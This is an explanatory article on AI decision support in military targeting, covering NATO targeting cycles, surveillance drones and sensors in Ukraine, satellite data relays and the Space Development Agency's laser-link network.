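# AI in military decision-making: surveillance robots, satellite links and the commander's judgement

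## How military decisions are made and where AI enters

Artificial intelligence in military decision-making means software that helps commanders and their staffs collect information, work out what is happening and choose what to do. Drones and satellites take pictures, networks carry them to a headquarters, and programs there pick out vehicles, place them on a map, suggest which ones to attack and draft the orders. An AI decision-support system does some or all of this for a person who makes the decision. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is different, although the line between the two is less firm than their names suggest.

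Decision-support software goes back to the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes early versions that ran on elaborate hand-written decision trees. Developers now train the software on large amounts of data, from which it learns patterns that nobody has spelled out. Israel, Ukraine and the United States have adopted such systems and China is experimenting with them, usually for targeting, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

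### Levels of war, commanders and staffs

Armed forces sort decisions into three levels, and one problem can require a decision at each. Suppose enemy rocket launchers are firing on a town. At the tactical level, which covers a single fight, an artillery commander decides whether to shell one launcher now or wait for a clearer view. At the operational level, which covers a campaign of many fights, the commander of the whole force decides that aircraft will attack launchers and ammunition depots for the next three days and leave the bridges for later. At the strategic level, which covers the aims and limits of the war, governments decide whether their forces may attack launchers across an international border.

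The 2021 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* links the levels of command through a chain of approvals. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves broad sets of targets. The joint commander's headquarters turns these into a ranked list, and the air, land and naval commands below it carry out the strikes.

Staff do most of the preparation for the commander. A NATO targeting staff includes at least intelligence officers, operations officers and a legal adviser. They propose targets, check them against the law and rank them, while certified analysts estimate the civilian harm a strike might cause. The commander sets the objectives at the start, approves the ranked list, and decides whether the expected harm would be excessive for the military gain. The harm estimate rests partly on computer models, and NATO treats it as an aid that cannot replace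 the commander's judgement.

AI decision support mostly takes over this kind of staff work, so its influence on the commander is easy to underestimate. A commander choosing among four proposals has no reason to think about the forty that a person or program left out.

### The decision loop and the targeting cycle

The best-known model of military decision-making is the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, developed by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Observing means gathering reports from scouts, sensors and one's own units. Orienting means making sense of those reports. For example, a column of trucks heading west could be a retreat, a supply run or a feint, and telling which requires knowledge of the enemy and the ground. Deciding means choosing a course of action, which is a plan stating which units do what, when and by which route. Acting means carrying out the plan, which changes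 the situation and starts the loop again. Speed is attractive because the side that completes the loop sooner leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the first three steps. The software sifts raw intelligence and assembles it into one picture (observe and orient), then generates and ranks courses of action (decide). Programs that format and send orders also help with the fourth (act). But the time saved depends on the slowest step. If a program produces target proposals in seconds and each takes ten minutes to check carefully, either the proposals pile up or the checks get shorter.

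For attacks, armed forces use a more detailed procedure, the targeting cycle, which NATO divides into six phases. First, the commander states the objectives and gives guidance on which targets may serve them. Staff then develop targets: they locate each candidate, describe what it does for the enemy, and submit it to a board that checks it against the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force). Protected places go on a no-strike list. In the third phase, analysts match targets to weapons and look for ways to reduce unwanted damage. The commander then gives final approval to a ranked list of targets, and the headquarters assigns forces to it. In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the strikes. Finally, staff assess the effects, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again, and their findings inform the next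 cycle.

This sequence suits deliberate targeting, which means striking targets planned in advance, but it is slow. The US cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours and routinely handles hundreds of targets, each of which needs an aircraft, a crew, weapons and often refuelling. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks repeatedly lost patience with the cycle because it still took three or four days to hit a few dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom saw this at first hand.

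Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly or too late to be included in the plan. Only a few aircraft stand by for it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) list its steps as find (detect something), fix (establish what and where it is), track (keep it in view), target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage (strike) and assess (check the result).

AI has entered some stages of the targeting cycle more than others. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found reports of AI being used to propose and rank targets and to track them before a strike. Blanchard and Bruun also saw a role for AI in assessing damage afterwards, but thought its use in setting a campaign's overall goals was still mostly an aspiration.

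### What an AI decision-support system does

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that the literature has no clear definition of AI systems for military decision-making, and instead define them by six functions. They use the Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, as their baseline.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects data of all kinds into one store and keeps it up to date | Drone video, weather reports and the positions of friendly units go into the same database |
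| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's job | A supply planner receives a list of the units likely to run short of ammunition |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer sets up a screen that shows only aircraft near one base |
| Automate | Performs routine steps that follow a decision | Once a person approves a strike, the software sends the fire order to an artillery unit |
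| Share | Passes chosen parts of the store to other authorised users | An allied headquarters receives the same map with secret details removed |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Target coordinates reach the artillery's control system without anyone retyping them |

Much of this work is data handling. According to a study of two processes, ammunition supply and the planning of air strikes, writing the software is a smaller obstacle than getting at the data, which sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

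CSET counts a system as decision support only if it performs all six functions. Blanchard and Bruun use a wider definition, under which it is enough for a system to do any one of three things: describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. A program that only marks vehicles in drone footage is decision support under their definition but just a component under CSET's. The wider definition is more useful for tracing errors, because a wrong mark can mislead a commander whatever else the software does.

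### Decision support and autonomous weapons

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that the most cited one comes from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive and covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an ...". Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

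The practical difference between an autonomous weapon and decision-support software is what happens after a mistake. If the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, an autonomous weapon attacks it unless something intervenes. With decision support, harm follows only if a person believes the report and acts on it, so safety depends on whether that person can question the output and has reason to.

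A system is commonly said to have a human in the loop when a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised ones. If the operator does nothing, the strike is prevented in the first case but allowed in the second.

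The same machine can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. The US Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s already contained rule-based programs that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activated them. An operator decides whether to fire in Patriot's manual mode but not in its "auto-fire" mode, so Blanchard and Bruun doubt that a fixed division between decision support and autonomous weapons is of much use at the moment of attack.

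Human approval can shrink to a formality while the written procedure stays the same. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that proposed people in Gaza as targets for the Israeli military. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, in many cases confirming only that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could clear 180 names an hour. The officer is formally in the loop because the procedure requires approval, but the software's proposal almost determines the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can also weaken human review. Critics raised the concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans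 can authenticate, critics warn*.

Whether a person's approval of a software recommendation amounts to a decision depends on things outside the software: how long the person has, what other evidence is at hand, and whether refusals are routine or have to be explained. Definitions built around the weapon don't account for these conditions. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it exempts systems that are not weapons, and software that only recommends targets would seem to be exempt. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole chain of software, from merging sensor data to choosing targets, as a weapon system. The rules would then cover software that has much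 of the influence on the decision, but it would be hard to say where the weapon system ends, since supply planners may use the same database.

### From camera to commander: an imagined case

A surveillance drone films a long truck beside a barn at dusk, some way behind the enemy's front line. Rockets came from this valley two days ago. Software marks the truck as a probable rocket launcher and sends an alert to a headquarters. Nobody had planned for this target, so the staff follow the dynamic procedure. People judge something at each of these points:

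1. Before the flight, an intelligence officer chose to search this valley and not the next one.
2. Months earlier, someone chose how confident the software must be before it raises an alert. A low setting buries analysts in farm machinery, and a high one lets launchers pass unreported.
3. An image analyst studies the video and decides whether the truck is a launcher or a timber lorry. NATO calls this step positive identification. It requires reasonable certainty about both what the object is and where it is, and Italy, in a reservation recorded by NATO (2016), places it in the "fix" step.
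4. An operations officer decides whether the truck is worth following. Keeping the drone overhead means giving up whatever it was due to look at next.
5. An analyst estimates who might be in the barn and what each available weapon would do to them. At dusk, with one camera, much of this is inference.
6. A legal adviser considers whether an attack would be lawful, and may ask for more intelligence first.
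7. The commander decides to strike, wait or leave the truck alone. This commander needs what NATO calls target engagement authority, the delegated power to approve a strike. The delegation may stop at a certain level of risk or expected civilian harm, and beyond it the question goes to a superior.
8. The crew carrying out the strike keep watching. If the truck turns out not to be military, or people walk out of the barn, they have to judge whether to call it off.
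9. Afterwards, analysts decide from new pictures what the strike destroyed and whom it hurt.

Software can produce an answer at nearly every one of these points. It can suggest where to fly, rank the truck against other targets, model the blast and compare before-and-after images. The nine judgements are also less independent than they look in a list. The operations officer ranks the truck, the weapons analyst plans for it and the lawyer advises on it, all on the assumption that it is a launcher. That assumption comes from the third point, where the person who identified the truck had already read the software's label. By the time the commander has to decide, the truck may be a red symbol on a map. The commander can ask to see the video again, but this takes a few minutes, and the truck may drive away in that time.

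## What surveillance robots collect

What a commander can know about a place depends on the sensor, the machine that carries it and how long that machine can stay there. In the imagined case, the drone filmed the truck at dusk with one camera. A radar would have given the headquarters different evidence, and a smaller drone might never have reached the valley.

### What the sensors measure

A daylight camera produces the images people read most easily, with colour, shape and shadow, but it needs light and clear air. An infrared camera measures the heat surfaces give off, so it works in darkness. A running engine or a person stands out against cold ground, but a truck that has been parked all night may be as cold as the field around it and therefore hard to pick out.

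A synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses as it moves and records the echoes from many points along its path. A computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which sharpens the image. The radar works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and its pulses pass through cloud. The image shows how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, with metal bright and smooth water dark, and analysts need training to read it.

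Radio interception covers wide areas but gives only rough locations. A receiver picks up transmissions from radios, radars and drone controllers and measures the direction they come from. Bearings taken from two different places cross at the transmitter. A bearing that is two degrees off misses by about 700 m at a distance of 20 km, so crews often use the result to choose where to point a camera. This method cannot detect a unit that keeps its radios off.

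Sound matters most under water, where light and radio waves fade quickly. Sonar either picks up the noise of engines and propellers or sends out a pulse and times the echo. On land, Ukraine detects approaching attack drones with thousands of microphones, most of them on poles rather than robots.

### The robots that carry them

The figures below are typical, and individual models differ widely.

| Kind | Usual sensors | Endurance | Coverage |
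|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | Daylight and infrared cameras | About half an hour | 7–15 km from its crew |
| Fixed-wing reconnaissance drone | Daylight and infrared cameras, sometimes a radio receiver | 2.5 hours or more | 30–100 km from its crew, and about 250 km for the most capable |
| Large high-altitude drone | Cameras, imaging radar, radio receivers | A day or more | Hundreds or thousands of kilometres from its base |
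| Ground robot | Cameras, laser scanners | Several hours | Whatever is in sight from near ground level |
| Uncrewed boat | Radar, cameras, sonar | Days to months | Ships within roughly 20 km |
| Uncrewed submarine | Sonar | Hours to months | Varies with depth, temperature and noise |

A quadcopter can hover over a trench and look straight into it. Kyrylo Liukov, who heads drone technology at a Ukrainian charity that equips soldiers, says in RBC-Ukraine's *How Reconnaissance Drones Are Used Most Effectively* (2026, in Ukrainian) that its weakness is its short reach, which forces the crew to work close to the front, where enemy drones hunt anything that moves. Russia uses quadcopters in great numbers to find targets for other weapons. Ukrainian forces downed 24,000 Russian copters in August 2026, or one a day for every 1.5 km of front (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian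 copter drones in August*).

Fixed-wing drones fly much further on the same energy because their wings provide lift, but they have to circle to keep a target in view. Manufacturers interviewed for RBC-Ukraine's *The "Eyes" of Reconnaissance* (2026) said that a range of 30 to 40 km and a flight time of an hour and a half used to be enough. They now consider 50 to 70 km the minimum, and flights last up to about three hours. Liukov puts the range of the most expensive Ukrainian models, GOR and RayBird, at 250 to 260 km, with a working height of 3,500 to 5,500 m. RBC-Ukraine's *Which Russian Reconnaissance Drones Pose the Greatest Threat* (2026) reports that Russia's Zala and Supercam drones find targets for the Lancet, a drone that destroys itself by crashing into its target.

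Large drones can watch one place for a day. The American MQ-9 Reaper flies for up to 27 hours at heights of up to 15 km, and the larger RQ-4 Global Hawk reaches about 18 km. They are expensive, slow and vulnerable to air-defence missiles. The United States used Reapers for surveillance and attack over Yemen in 2025, and the Houthi movement shot down at least seven in March and April.

A hedge or a low wall can block a ground robot's view, but the robot can wait in one spot with its engine off. Ukraine has tested more than 70 types for tasks including reconnaissance, according to *Drone Wars* from The Reset, a British politician's newsletter. Soldiers of Ukraine's National Guard scanned a route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map, which their robot then followed for almost 20 km without a driver, so the crew could watch for mines and drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan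 the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

Denmark began a trial of four Saildrone Voyagers in the Baltic in June 2025, after a series of breaks in undersea cables. These ten-metre boats run on wind and sunlight and carry radar, cameras and sonar. Navies publish far less about what uncrewed submarines observe. During an exercise in 2025, operators in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's 12-metre *Excalibur* while it was in British waters, though this tested remote control more than surveillance. A submerged robot cannot send live video by radio, so it must surface before it can send most of what it records.

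Imaging satellites cover wide areas. The American company Planet states that its satellites photograph the Earth's entire landmass every day. Its widest-coverage images have pixels about 3 m across, so a truck is only about two pixels long. Other satellites see much finer detail over smaller areas, and the radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE can take images through cloud. SLDinfo's *Ukraine as a Kill Web Laboratory* (2026) credits such satellites with giving Ukraine's drone footage the wider context it needs for attacks far behind the front. But a satellite in low orbit passes over a place in minutes, so its images miss a truck that arrives after one pass and leaves before the next.

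### Seeing detail or seeing widely

The amount of detail in a picture follows from simple geometry. For a camera that looks straight down:

ground size of a pixel = height × pixel size on the sensor / focal length of the lens

Take a drone at 3,000 m with 4-micrometre pixels and a 100 mm lens. The formula gives 3,000 m × 0.000004 m / 0.1 m = 0.12 m, so each pixel covers 12 cm of ground. A 6 m vehicle spans 50 pixels, which is probably enough to tell a flatbed from a closed lorry. But a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers only 230 m. A shorter lens widens the view and a longer one narrows it:

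| Lens | Ground size of a pixel | 6 m vehicle | Person 50 cm across | Width of frame | Time to film 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 48 cm | 12 pixels | 1 pixel | 920 m | 1.2 hours |
| 100 mm | 12 cm | 50 pixels | 4 pixels | 230 m | 4.8 hours |
| 400 mm | 3 cm | 200 pixels | 17 pixels | 58 m | 19 hours |

The last column assumes that the drone flies at 90 km/h in parallel strips, with no turns and no overlap, so a real search takes longer. Even under these assumptions, a drone with three hours of fuel cannot film a 10 by 10 km square at 12 cm per pixel. Crews therefore search with a wide view and zoom in on anything suspicious, so they get no close view of a vehicle that they overlook at 12 pixels.

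Zooming in also removes the surroundings. With the truck in the middle of a 230 m frame, the crew sees 115 m to either side. A family walking up a lane 150 m away is out of view but could reach the truck in under two minutes. The 25 mm lens would show the family, but only as a few single pixels that nobody would recognise as people. The narrow view is best for identifying a target but poor for checking who is nearby, so the staff who estimate civilian harm need both narrow and wide views.

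Cameras capture less detail from greater heights and in darkness. From 5,500 m, the top of the working range Liukov gives for GOR and RayBird, each pixel behind the 100 mm lens covers 22 cm and the vehicle shrinks to 27 pixels. A common type of infrared sensor is only 640 pixels wide, with each pixel 12 micrometres across. Behind the same lens at 3,000 m, it covers the same 230 m of ground, but the vehicle spans 17 pixels instead of 50 and a person hardly more than one. Haze and vibration blur the picture further.

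A second drone or a sensor with more pixels helps, although the sensor's larger images take more capacity to transmit. Flying lower gives finer detail immediately but brings the drone closer to enemy fire.

### Watching the front in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine watch the front with so many drones that movements have become very hard to hide. Thousands of drones fly along the 1,200 km front every day, and almost any movement there is dangerous, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

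Ukraine's military software Delta includes a module in which units log their drone and robot missions. By 1 October 2026 it held nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions and just over 3 million strike missions, according to Defence Ministry figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Ninefold Growth* (2026). Reconnaissance made up about two-fifths of all entries, which also cover supply flights, minelaying and the interception of other drones. Units entered about 196,000 results a month at the start of the year and more than 1.8 million in September. Some of that growth may reflect better record-keeping, because units earn points for verified results and can spend them on equipment.

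Ukraine's count of Russian losses gives a rough idea of the scale of Russia's drone use. Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and 22 October 2026, including nearly 248,000 fixed-wing and 125,000 multirotor drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). The ministry checks each hit on video. Many of these drones were weapons, however, and the shape of the airframe does not reveal the mission. For September, the air force listed only 1,009 reconnaissance drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026), but it counted more than 48,000 smaller tactical drones separately without dividing them by task. The number of Russian drones used for surveillance rather than attack therefore remains uncertain.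 The Australian Army Research Centre sees a general shift of uncrewed systems from passive observation to attack, and a quadcopter that can drop a grenade can do both on one flight.

Ground robots mostly carry things. Ukrainian robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. The count has no category for observation. A supply robot's cameras show its operator the road, but a drone overhead shows far more of the area for less money.

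Figures for Russian ground robots are less reliable. Ukraine announced that it had hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, while its General Staff counted 3,213 for the whole war up to 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). A count for one year cannot exceed a count for five unless they measure different things, such as hits and confirmed losses.

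### What defeats surveillance

Weather limits what drones can collect. A camera at 3,000 m cannot film the ground through cloud at 1,000 m. The crew can fly the drone below the cloud, but people on the ground can then hear it and aim at it. Rain, snow and strong wind ground small drones or make them hard to control.

Camouflage removes the cues that an observer relies on. A net breaks up a vehicle's outline, insulation hides the heat of its engine, and a barn hides the whole vehicle. Decoys supply the cues without the vehicle. A plywood launcher can deceive a daylight camera, but it also needs a heater to deceive an infrared camera and metal to deceive a radar, so it helps to look at the same object with several sensors. Observers also look for things that are harder to fake, such as fresh wheel tracks and a crew at work.

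A decoy uses up flying time even if the crew soon identifies it. A representative of Skyeton, which makes RayBird, told RBC-Ukraine that a single flight used to find many objects fairly quickly, but that finding and checking them now takes much more time and analysis. If a drone has two hours over its search area and each check takes ten minutes, the crew can check twelve objects. If nine of those are decoys, the crew finds only three real targets. Crews who have learned to expect decoys may also dismiss a real launcher as fake.

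Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link to its crew and the signals it receives from navigation satellites. Eduard Lysenko of the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy says GPS does not work at the front because of jamming. Designers have responded with encrypted digital links, ground beacons that replace the satellites, and software that works out the drone's position from the landscape below. Poor navigation also makes the intelligence less accurate, because a crew calculates a target's coordinates from the drone's position and the angle of its camera. At 3,000 m, an error of one degree in that angle shifts the target's calculated position by about 50 m.

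Lysenko added that most lost reconnaissance drones are shot down. Losses were already severe in the first months of the 2022 invasion, when a Ukrainian quadcopter lasted about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six. Fixed-wing drones at medium height then had some protection because a missile cost far more than the drone. Cheap interceptor drones have removed that protection. In December 2026 Ukrainian paratroopers used them to bring down two new-model Russian reconnaissance drones despite electronic countermeasures, according to Militarnyi's *82nd Air Assault Brigade Shoots Down Two Russian Ayaks V300 Reconnaissance UAVs* (2026). Russia also uses interceptors against Ukrainian reconnaissance drones, and it has begun to arm some of its own drones with guns that fire nets at attackers, as Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026)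 reported.

These losses create gaps in a headquarters' record. If the drone goes down at 14:10 and its replacement arrives at 14:40, the staff have to guess whether the truck they see now is the one they saw before, and whether anyone entered the barn in between.

### What a camera cannot show

Even in perfect weather with no enemy interference, cameras record only surfaces. An infrared camera measures the temperature of a wall and cannot see the people behind it. To learn who is inside a building, an army has to watch the doors long enough to count people in and out, or ask someone who knows. The count will miss anyone who was already inside when it began.

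Images do not show intent. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe, and at 12 cm per pixel, a rifle that might show which he is doing is less than one pixel wide. More footage does not necessarily help. On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours. Analysts took the driver for a bomber and the containers he loaded for explosives, and the resulting strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The cameras had recorded his movements accurately, but the analysts had interpreted each stop to fit what they already believed.

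Software can correctly identify a car without showing what its occupants intend. Commanders have to learn that from other sources, such as intercepted conversations, informants or familiarity with local life, each of which can also mislead them.

### More footage than analysts

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan already produced more video than the available trained analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent about 3 percent of their day analysing data and the rest assembling it.

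The best-known estimate of the surplus comes from Maxar, an American satellite company, whose chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up with that one company's imagery would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). Maxar has an interest in selling automated analysis, and its estimate presumably includes a lot of empty sea and desert that no army needs to examine. But even if only one image in a hundred mattered, reviewing those images would take more than 300 analysts, and CSIS notes that the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's.

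Ukraine's surplus is different because someone usually watches drone video live. The pictures go to command posts, where pilots mark targets or pass them on. But there is little time for a second look, such as comparing today's footage of a village with last week's and noticing that a shed has moved. If each of the 3.6 million logged reconnaissance missions produced only half an hour of video, watching all of it once would take about 900 working years.

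Armies rarely know in advance which hour of video will matter, so it is hard for them to collect less. Software scans the video first and marks possible vehicles and people for an analyst to check. An analyst with a queue of marked images has little time for the unmarked ones, so a launcher that the software misses may sit in the archive unseen.

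## How satellites carry the data

The drone in the imagined case films a truck, but the staff who might approve a strike are somewhere else. Radio waves at the frequencies used for video travel in nearly straight lines. From 3,000 m, a drone's horizon is about 195 km away, and hills bring it closer. The video needs a relay, such as another aircraft or a satellite, to reach a headquarters beyond the horizon. Most small drones have no satellite equipment, so their crews receive the video by ordinary radio and send it on through a satellite terminal on the ground. Larger drones carry their own terminals.

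### From the drone to headquarters and back

A high-definition camera taking 30 pictures a second produces about 1.5 gigabits of raw data per second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 30). The drone compresses this roughly 300-fold, to about 5 megabits per second, mostly by sending only what changes from one picture to the next. It then encrypts the stream and transmits it to a satellite. If that satellite has a line of sight to a ground station, it sends the stream straight down. Otherwise the satellites relay the stream from one to the next until it reaches one that does. Optical fibre carries the video from the ground station to the headquarters, where computers decrypt it and people or software examine it.

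An order goes back along the same route and is much smaller than the video. A 500-byte message, enough for a set of coordinates and an instruction, takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 5 megabits per second. A viewer won't notice one missing video frame, but a missing digit in a coordinate could send a weapon to the wrong place, so the receiver checks that each message is complete and the sender repeats any that fail.

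### High and low orbits

A geostationary satellite circles above the equator at 35,786 km, where one orbit takes exactly as long as one rotation of the Earth. It therefore stays over the same spot, and about 42 percent of the Earth's surface is in its view. Radio waves travel at 299,792 km per second, so a signal that goes straight up and straight down takes:

2 × 35,786 km / 299,792 km/s = 0.239 s, or 239 milliseconds

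For a satellite at 550 km, in low Earth orbit, the same calculation gives about 4 milliseconds. But at most 4 percent of the Earth's surface is visible from that height, so a signal to another continent also has to travel between satellites or through a cable. Travelling 10,000 km takes about 33 milliseconds by laser in space and about 50 in glass fibre, because glass slows light by roughly a third.

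| Route over 10,000 km | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| One geostationary satellite | 239 ms | 477 ms |
| Low satellite to a nearby ground station, then fibre | 54 ms | 107 ms |
| Low satellites joined by lasers | 37 ms | 74 ms |

These are minimum times for satellites directly overhead. A satellite orbiting at 550 km is about 1,120 km away when it is 25 degrees above the horizon, which doubles the 4-millisecond travel time. Compression, encryption and network queues add further delay, which can easily be longer than the low-orbit travel time.

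A signal takes about 239 milliseconds to travel through a geostationary satellite. This delay matters to a pilot steering a drone by remote control, who sees the result of each movement almost half a second late because the command and the returning video are both delayed. It also matters in missile defence, since a missile flying at 2 km per second covers nearly 480 m in that time. It makes no difference to an analyst who needs ten minutes to decide whether a parked truck is a launcher.

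Low orbits have other advantages. The satellite is 65 times closer, so with the same transmitter and antennas the signal arrives about 4,200 times stronger (65²), and a small vehicle can carry a terminal. A network of hundreds of satellites is also harder to destroy, because if an enemy disables one, others can route traffic around it. *Laser Communications* (2025), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an official who described the large satellites in higher orbits as "big, fat, juicy targets". However, low satellites wear out sooner, and two government cost studies cited by GAO found that they could cost more to maintain over many years than higher ones with comparable coverage.

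### Sending everything or processing on board

At 5 megabits per second per stream, 100 drones sending one stream each need 500 megabits per second. One laser link between satellites could carry that. The Space Development Agency (SDA), which is building a relay network for the Pentagon, sets a standard of 2.5 gigabits per second per link, enough for 500 streams if the link carried nothing else.

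The tighter limit is usually the radio link up to the first satellite, because all the drones over one battlefield share the same frequencies. Suppose the satellite can receive 200 megabits per second from that area. Then 40 drones can send full-quality video, or all 100 can send 2 megabits per second each. The lower rate requires heavier compression, which removes fine detail first. A person filmed from 3,000 m through a 100 mm lens is only four pixels wide even before this heavier compression.

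Onboard processing avoids much of this traffic. Software on the drone examines the video and sends only its results, such as a label, a position and a small still picture of the object. If each alert takes 10 kilobytes and each drone sends one a minute, 100 drones need about 0.13 megabits per second instead of 500. Short transmissions also give an enemy less time to locate the drone, and they may still get through a weak or jammed link.

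But the headquarters then sees only what the software selected. A still picture 200 pixels wide at 12 cm per pixel shows 24 m of ground, which is enough to check the truck but far too little to show a family coming up the lane. The drone can record the full video, but the recording is lost if an interceptor brings the drone down.

As a compromise, drones can send alerts with low-quality video and let analysts request the full stream. If 100 drones send 0.5 megabits per second each and ten of them switch to full quality, the total is about 100 megabits per second, a fifth of what full-quality video from all 100 would take. The low-quality video also gives analysts some view of the surroundings.

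An imaging satellite can also send its data either directly to a ground station or through a relay network. A picture of a 10 by 10 km area with 30 cm pixels contains about 13 gigabits before compression. Without a relay, the satellite may have to hold the picture for much of its roughly 90-minute orbit before it passes a ground station. Over a 2.5-gigabit-per-second laser link to a relay network, it could send the picture in about five seconds.

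### Laser links and handovers

A laser terminal is a small telescope that sends and receives light. According to developers and defence documents cited by GAO, it carries data at 10 to 40 times the rate of radio, with a beam about 1,000 times narrower. Because a receiver has to be almost exactly in its path, the beam is hard to intercept but also hard to aim.

Two terminals connect in three steps. In pointing, each one calculates from orbital data where the other should be and turns towards it. In acquisition, they search a small patch of sky until each detects the other's light. In tracking, they keep correcting their aim while the data flow. A beam that widens by 15 m for every 1,000 km is 75 m across after 5,000 km. A receiver crossing the line of sight at 7.7 km per second, a typical speed in low orbit, moves almost 130 m while the light travels that distance, so the sender has to aim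 ahead of it. Slight vibration in either satellite can break the link.

Satellites in the same orbit keep roughly the same relative positions and may need to connect only once. Satellites in different orbits move in and out of each other's view, so their terminals must repeatedly connect to new satellites. The network's software must change the data's route according to which links will exist at each moment.

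Users on the ground and in the air also have to change satellites, because a satellite in low orbit stays in view of a ground station for only about ten minutes. Before it sets, the user's terminal has to point its antenna at another satellite and the network has to start sending incoming data to that satellite, or the video freezes.

Clouds can block a laser between a satellite and the ground, so a network can send the data to a station under clear sky or use radio for the link to the ground. Radio carries data more slowly, but clouds hardly affect it.

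### Link 16 from space

An aircraft assigned to a strike may have no broadband satellite terminal, but it probably has Link 16, the tactical radio network of US and allied forces. The terminals take turns transmitting in time slots, 128 per second. Their messages have fixed formats, so an aircraft's computer can show a target on the pilot's display without anyone typing it in. The network carries too little data for good video, and its signals normally reach only as far as the radio horizon unless another aircraft relays them.

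A satellite with a Link 16 radio can send the message. Once the commander approves an attack on the truck, the order could go up from the headquarters, cross between satellites by laser and come down as a Link 16 message to an aircraft near the valley. The satellite has to allow for the delay, because a signal from 1,000 km up takes more than 3 milliseconds to arrive, which is over a third of a time slot.

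SDA's satellites have already sent targeting data through Link 16, according to Breaking Defense's *What is the Pentagon's 'Space Data Network'* (2026). Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, told TWZ that users anywhere on Earth would always have at least one such satellite overhead, and possibly two to four. That requires many more satellites than the agency has in orbit.

### The Space Development Agency's network

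SDA buys satellites in batches, or tranches, about every two years. Some detect and track missiles, while others, called the Transport Layer, relay data. SDA launched 27 satellites in its demonstration batch, Tranche 0, in 2023 and 2024. Based on the contracts, GAO identified eight laser capabilities that the batch could have demonstrated. By December 2024, one of the batch's four contractors had achieved three of them, another had achieved one, and the other two had achieved none.

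Only the easier steps had succeeded. Satellites in the same orbit, with terminals from the same manufacturer, had linked and transferred data, and a link to the ground had worked. Nobody had connected terminals from different manufacturers or satellites in different orbits. A working mesh, in which data can take many routes, needs both kinds of link. The first contractor to link two satellites took about 11 months. In a separate experiment that SDA supported, two satellites connected at 113 km instead of the planned 2,400 km because of propulsion trouble. The agency's contracts require links of up to 6,500 km.

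By then SDA had awarded almost $10 billion in contracts for the next two tranches. The agency argued that buying every two years lets it adopt new technology quickly, and that a delay in one tranche doesn't have to delay the next. GAO objected that the later tranches used more complex versions of designs that had not yet worked, and recommended demonstrating the lasers before investing further. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations and added comments.

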